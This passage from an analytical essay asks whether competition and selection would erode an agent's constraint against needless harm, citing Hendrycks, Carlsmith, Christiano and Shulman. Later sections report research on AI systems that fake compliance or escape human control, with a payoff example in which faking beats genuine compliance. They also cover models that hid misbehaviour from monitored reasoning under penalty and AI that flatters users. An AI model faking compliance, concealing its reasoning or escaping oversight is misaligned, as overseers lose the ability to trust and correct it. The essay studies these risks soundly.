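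The simulation can't confirm that argument, because the universal agents were also the most generous. In the researchers' records, only selfish agents robbed anyone, although reciprocal and kin-focused agents were also free to. So the ban on robbery did not make universal agents behave differently from reciprocal ones. Testing whether the ban matters would require an agent that never harms others but doesn't help them either, and another that is generous to everybody but robs people when it benefits from doing so. The agents' decisions also came from a model trained on human writing, in which cheats often fare badly, and this may have affected how they treated selfish agents.

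### Constraints against harm, or only cooperation?

Most of these results favour agents that cooperate with partners who can recognise them and choose whether to deal with them. We can infer little from them about harm to anyone else. Suppose two of Gauthier's constrained agents could each get 2.5 instead of 2 by dumping their waste on a third party who has no way to respond. A pair that did so would grow faster than a pair that refused, and its members would still be keeping their agreement with each other. Selection for cooperation can therefore favour groups that harm outsiders. Gauthier accepted part of this implication, since he held that animals fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

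The trust experiments are the best evidence that selection could favour a constraint against harm itself. Participants trust the person who would spare the victim in the dilemmas, even though the victim is a stranger to them. They may reason that someone who won't sacrifice a stranger won't sacrifice them either. Such reasoning would give even outsiders some protection, as long as potential partners learn how an agent treats outsiders and care about it.

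Whether selection favours the builder's ban depends on who owns the homes and who awards the contracts. If the owners are also voters or customers, demolishing their homes is bad for business, and even a builder that cared only about profit might avoid it. If the owners are poor and live far away, the ban is profitable only when customers hear about the demolitions and hold them against the firm. And if the firm doesn't need customers, partners or anyone's goodwill, as might one day be true of a very powerful AI system, none of these models gives us reason to expect selection to preserve the ban.

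## What competition among advanced agents would do to a constraint against needless harm

A very powerful AI system that didn't need anyone's goodwill could still have rivals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among such systems will favour selfish ones, and that systems with weaker side-constraints will usually outperform those with stronger ones.

### Hendrycks's argument

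Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Natural selection will act on AI systems.
2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The things that make animals and people help one another will not make AI systems help people.
4. People will be too busy competing with each other to prevent this.
5. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its genes or code, at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. A lion that kills another male's cubs so that their mother will mate with him sooner is selfish in this sense.

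Line 1 is easy to accept because selection requires only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast the variants spread. Companies already offer many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. But web browsers meet the same conditions, as Hendrycks points out, so we can't infer from line 1 which traits will spread.

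In support of line 2, he compares a system that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second may seldom break the law, but it can whenever that would benefit it, so it should do at least as well as the first. This follows if others treat the two systems alike. But constrained agents can gain from being recognised and trusted, so line 2 is most plausible for harm that nobody notices or that nobody with power minds.

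Line 3 seems right. Animals often help those who will return the favour, but people may have little to offer AI systems that do everything better. Hendrycks remarks that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives, but people are not close relatives of AI systems. Groups of AI systems that cooperate may do better than groups that don't, but they need not include people.

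Most of the dispute is about line 4. Hendrycks expects companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because those that refuse will fall behind. If the systems then design their own successors, many generations could pass before people noticed any change. He doesn't think this is inevitable, and he recommends regulation, limits on what AI systems may do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

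### Selection by people

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that natural selection comes in degrees. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People decide which systems to keep and copy, and can choose docile and obedient ones. The two therefore doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems. But they agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

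Boudry still thinks evolution is a better reason to worry than the claim that any intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he says that selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich. It predicts that if people select AI systems for being useful, the systems will flatter their users rather than try to dominate them, and may confirm a vulnerable person's delusions.

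This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems seizing power, but less so about whether they would keep constraints against harm. An obedient builder demolishes whatever its client wants demolished. People sometimes select for harmful behaviour, as when they bred dogs to fight as well as to herd sheep, and a client who wants the most valuable road will prefer the builder that takes route A.

People also choose between systems by how they behave in tests, which may not show what the systems will do elsewhere. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), selection pressure is the weight that developers give to test results when they choose models for the next generation. Because no test measures good values perfectly, this pressure can favour models that fake them.

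The companies making these choices also compete with each other. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). But in September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving a new model over safety concerns, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). So competition can weaken a promise of restraint, though it doesn't always stop a company from holding back a product. These were companies' decisions about their models, however, and are very little evidence of whether an agent's own constraints would last.

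### Agents that value only expansion

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive unlimited competition. He separated two problems that people often run together.

In an arms race, both sides build weapons that neither would want if the other had none. Both end up worse off, so both have a reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about problems of this kind, because better technology may make such agreements easier to reach and enforce.

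He is more worried about agents whose values give them an advantage that no agreement would remove. His main example is agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning up a whole galaxy would get an agent to the next one 1% faster. Two agents with other plans for the galaxies could agree not to do this. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to consume the galaxy.

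Carlsmith also lists deontological constraints as a possible disadvantage, since an agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may face one that doesn't. He admits that he makes his case easier to argue by picking whichever rival would be the most dangerous. Real rivals might have constraints too. There may also be no competitor that is best in every setting, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

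He tentatively answers that people would have to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. He also finds this frightening, because the control it requires could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

It also raises a difficulty for constrained agents, which might be unable to stop a locust by permitted means. A ban on needless harm is more useful in this case than a ban on all harm, because it allows an agent to use force when nothing gentler would work. An agent that may never harm anyone would have to rely on others to stop the locust.

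### The same strategy for every goal

Paul Christiano argued more hopefully in 2013 that an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons as a selfish one to survive, gather resources and defend itself, because it can then do more good later. *Should we expect the future to be good?*, which criticises the argument, quotes his conclusion: "What natural selection selects for is patience." On his account, if all patient agents adopt the same strategy for growth, competition no longer favours some goals over others.

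Carl Shulman gives an example in which having better goals barely slows a civilisation's expansion. Two civilisations are spreading through space, and one is interested only in expanding. The other wants to turn stars into homes for people with rich, happy lives, but it can expand just as hard first and build the homes once no more galaxies are within reach. Its probes have to carry instructions for building the homes, which Shulman suggests might slow the probes by only a trillionth. At that rate, when the first civilisation has travelled ten billion light years, the second is about a hundredth of a light year behind.

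One difficulty is making sure that an agent's successors share its goals. If a new design would be much more capable but might have different goals, an agent that cares about happy people has to test it first, while an agent that is content with any powerful successor can use it immediately. Shulman points out that computers can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so goals should change far less by accident than genes do. That protects against copying mistakes, but it doesn't help an agent predict what a completely new kind of mind will want.

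*Should we expect the future to be good?* adds that people who care about the distant future have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they worry more about getting it wrong. Someone who wants power for the next ten years may reshape institutions without hesitating. But patience doesn't guarantee good values, since fanatics can be patient too, and they are more willing to violate side-constraints.

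The essay illustrates this with the replicator equation, which describes how the shares of different groups in a population change:

rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

In the example, people with good long-term values start as 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start as 0.2% and have a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else has a growth rate of 1. The first group's share rises to just over 20% while it is growing faster than average, then falls as the fanatics take over. The numbers are illustrative, and the author thinks it implausible that any group would keep such a lead for long. But the example shows that a group's early success is poor evidence that it will last.

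More fundamentally, Christiano's argument works for goals but not for side-constraints. A civilisation that wants happy people can postpone creating them, but an agent that is forbidden to harm people can't harm them now and obey the ban later, because the ban covers what it does now. It therefore can't copy the fastest strategy if that strategy involves harming people.

An agent that treats harm as a penalty to weigh against gains can copy the strategy, and over a long race it may have strong reasons to. Suppose a builder loses 1,000 points for each home it demolishes and judges its plans by its total in a hundred years. At a continuous growth rate of 10% a year, a gain of 0.05 points today grows to about 1,100 points by then, so the builder will demolish a home for it. A penalty that looks large enough to rule out almost any demolition for a single road offers hardly any protection when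 gains compound and the penalty stays the same.

### A small cost over a long time

If the fastest strategy does involve harm, much depends on how much faster it is. Suppose a constraint lowers an agent's continuous growth rate from 10% a year to 9.9%. After t years, its holdings relative to its rival's are

starting ratio × e^(−0.001 × t)

The table gives the result for this cost and for two others, if both agents start with the same amount.

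| Constrained agent's growth rate | Its holdings relative to the rival's after 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.99% | 99% | 90% |
| 9.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 9.5% | 61% | 0.7% |

At 9.9%, the constrained agent would hardly notice the difference within a human lifetime, and after a century it would be about 20,000 times richer than when it started. It may be quite satisfied if it cares only about what it can do with its own resources. *On Evolved Values* accepts that an agent may choose not to compete for evolutionary success, but says that it must then expect tendencies like its own to make up a shrinking share of future behaviour.

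An agent that holds the constraint could make up for the disadvantage by saving more than a rival that consumes much of what it has. This wouldn't work against a "locust", an agent that already puts all its resources into growth.

The calculation also assumes that growth continues at the same rate. If it stops for both agents after 200 years, because they have run out of materials or places to go, the constrained agent has 82% as much as its rival from then on. In space, growth can't stay exponential for long, because an agent can't expand faster than light and the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. That is why Shulman thinks a small loss of speed matters so little. If there were unclaimed galaxies in every direction forever, even his one-trillionth difference in speed would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one.

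An agent can also lose what it already has. Suppose defence is easy enough that an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win. If the two agents start out equal, the constrained one is safe for about 1,100 years at a growth rate of 9.9%, and safe indefinitely if growth stops before then. But if a 5% advantage is enough for a successful attack, it is in danger after 49 years. Some people expect defence to be easier in space because distance makes attacks slow and expensive. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. Large structures that can't dodge would be easy targets, and some weapons might destroy everything without capturing anything.

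Other agents can also remove the advantage by punishing harm. In this example, harming people adds 0.1 percentage points to the rival's growth rate. A 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of its holdings would cancel that gain. The punishers don't have to catch every offence, but they must be strong enough to impose the loss and willing to accept what they lose by doing so.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that can comply with human rules, pretend to comply, or escape human control. Systems that genuinely comply are sometimes punished by mistake, while those that fake compliance or escape avoid the penalty. Heavier punishment therefore isn't always better. Selection favours genuine compliance only when the penalty falls within a certain range, and under some conditions no size of penalty works.

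To see why, suppose that a system loses 1 point by complying and still has a 2% chance of being punished by mistake. If it breaks the rules openly, it loses nothing up front but has a 50% chance of being punished. If it fakes compliance, it loses 3 points and is never caught. Breaking the rules openly is then best if the penalty is below about 2.1 points, faking compliance is best if the penalty is above 100, and genuine compliance is best only in between.

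A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), gives this worry some support. They penalised AI models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning, and under enough pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Selection can also favour faking without any system planning it. If it has, most of the population may look well behaved until the penalties end, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* points out.

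### The cost of avoiding needless harm

The arithmetic applies to any constraint that puts an agent at a disadvantage, but a ban on needless harm may disadvantage it much less than other constraints would, depending on how one interprets the ban.

On the strict reading, a harm is needless only if another option serves the agent's end at least as well. To obey the ban, the agent then only has to check whether there is such an option. Suppose checking uses up a millionth of the agent's gains, which lowers its annual growth rate from 10% to 9.99999%. Its holdings would take almost seven million years to fall to half those of an otherwise identical rival that doesn't check. Over any shorter period, luck would matter far more than selection. If other agents disapproved even slightly of needless harm, the rival would lose more from their disapproval than the agent loses by checking.

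Checking might take more work than this if the agent had to search for gentler plans it wouldn't otherwise have considered. It could limit the work by comparing only the plans it had already drawn up, though it would then miss some ways of avoiding harm. It could also share what it found. Once one builder has worked out how to move the storage yard without losing anything, every copy of that builder can do the same without repeating the search.

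Apart from this small disadvantage, nothing in Hendrycks's argument counts against a strict ban. By selfish behaviour he means harming others when this helps the agent to spread, and a strict ban allows that. Even a locust could follow such a ban. It would spare a town if it could expand just as fast by going round it, but the ban would let it destroy the town if using the town's land, materials and energy would speed up its expansion at all.

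The tolerant reading protects people much better, but an agent that follows it gives up value repeatedly. Suppose a builder will give up as much as 5% of a project's value to avoid harm, and its growth rate is proportional to the value of its projects. If it has to give up the full 5% on one project in five, its average gain falls by 1%, and its growth rate falls from 10% a year to 9.9%. If it has to do so on every project, its growth rate falls to 9.5%, and after a thousand years it has less than a hundredth as much as a rival that gives up nothing. If it has to do so on only one project in fifty, it still has 90% as much as the rival after a thousand years.

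Selection may also change the ban without removing it. Among builders with tolerant bans, those that will give up at most 4% grow slightly faster than those that will give up 5%, and those that will give up at most 3% grow faster still. If builders vary in this way and nothing else affects their growth, the tolerant ban gradually turns into the strict one. By then selection has almost stopped, but most of the protection has been lost. If every builder has the same ban and copies it exactly, there is no variation for selection to act on, and the ban can last even though it slows growth.

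Punishment changes the outcome of this process. The builder gains 0.8 points for each extra home it destroys by switching from route C to B, or from B to A. If other agents impose penalties of more than 0.8 points per home on average, route C becomes the most profitable of the three. Selection then favours builders that spare the homes, whether because of a ban or because they have calculated the penalties.
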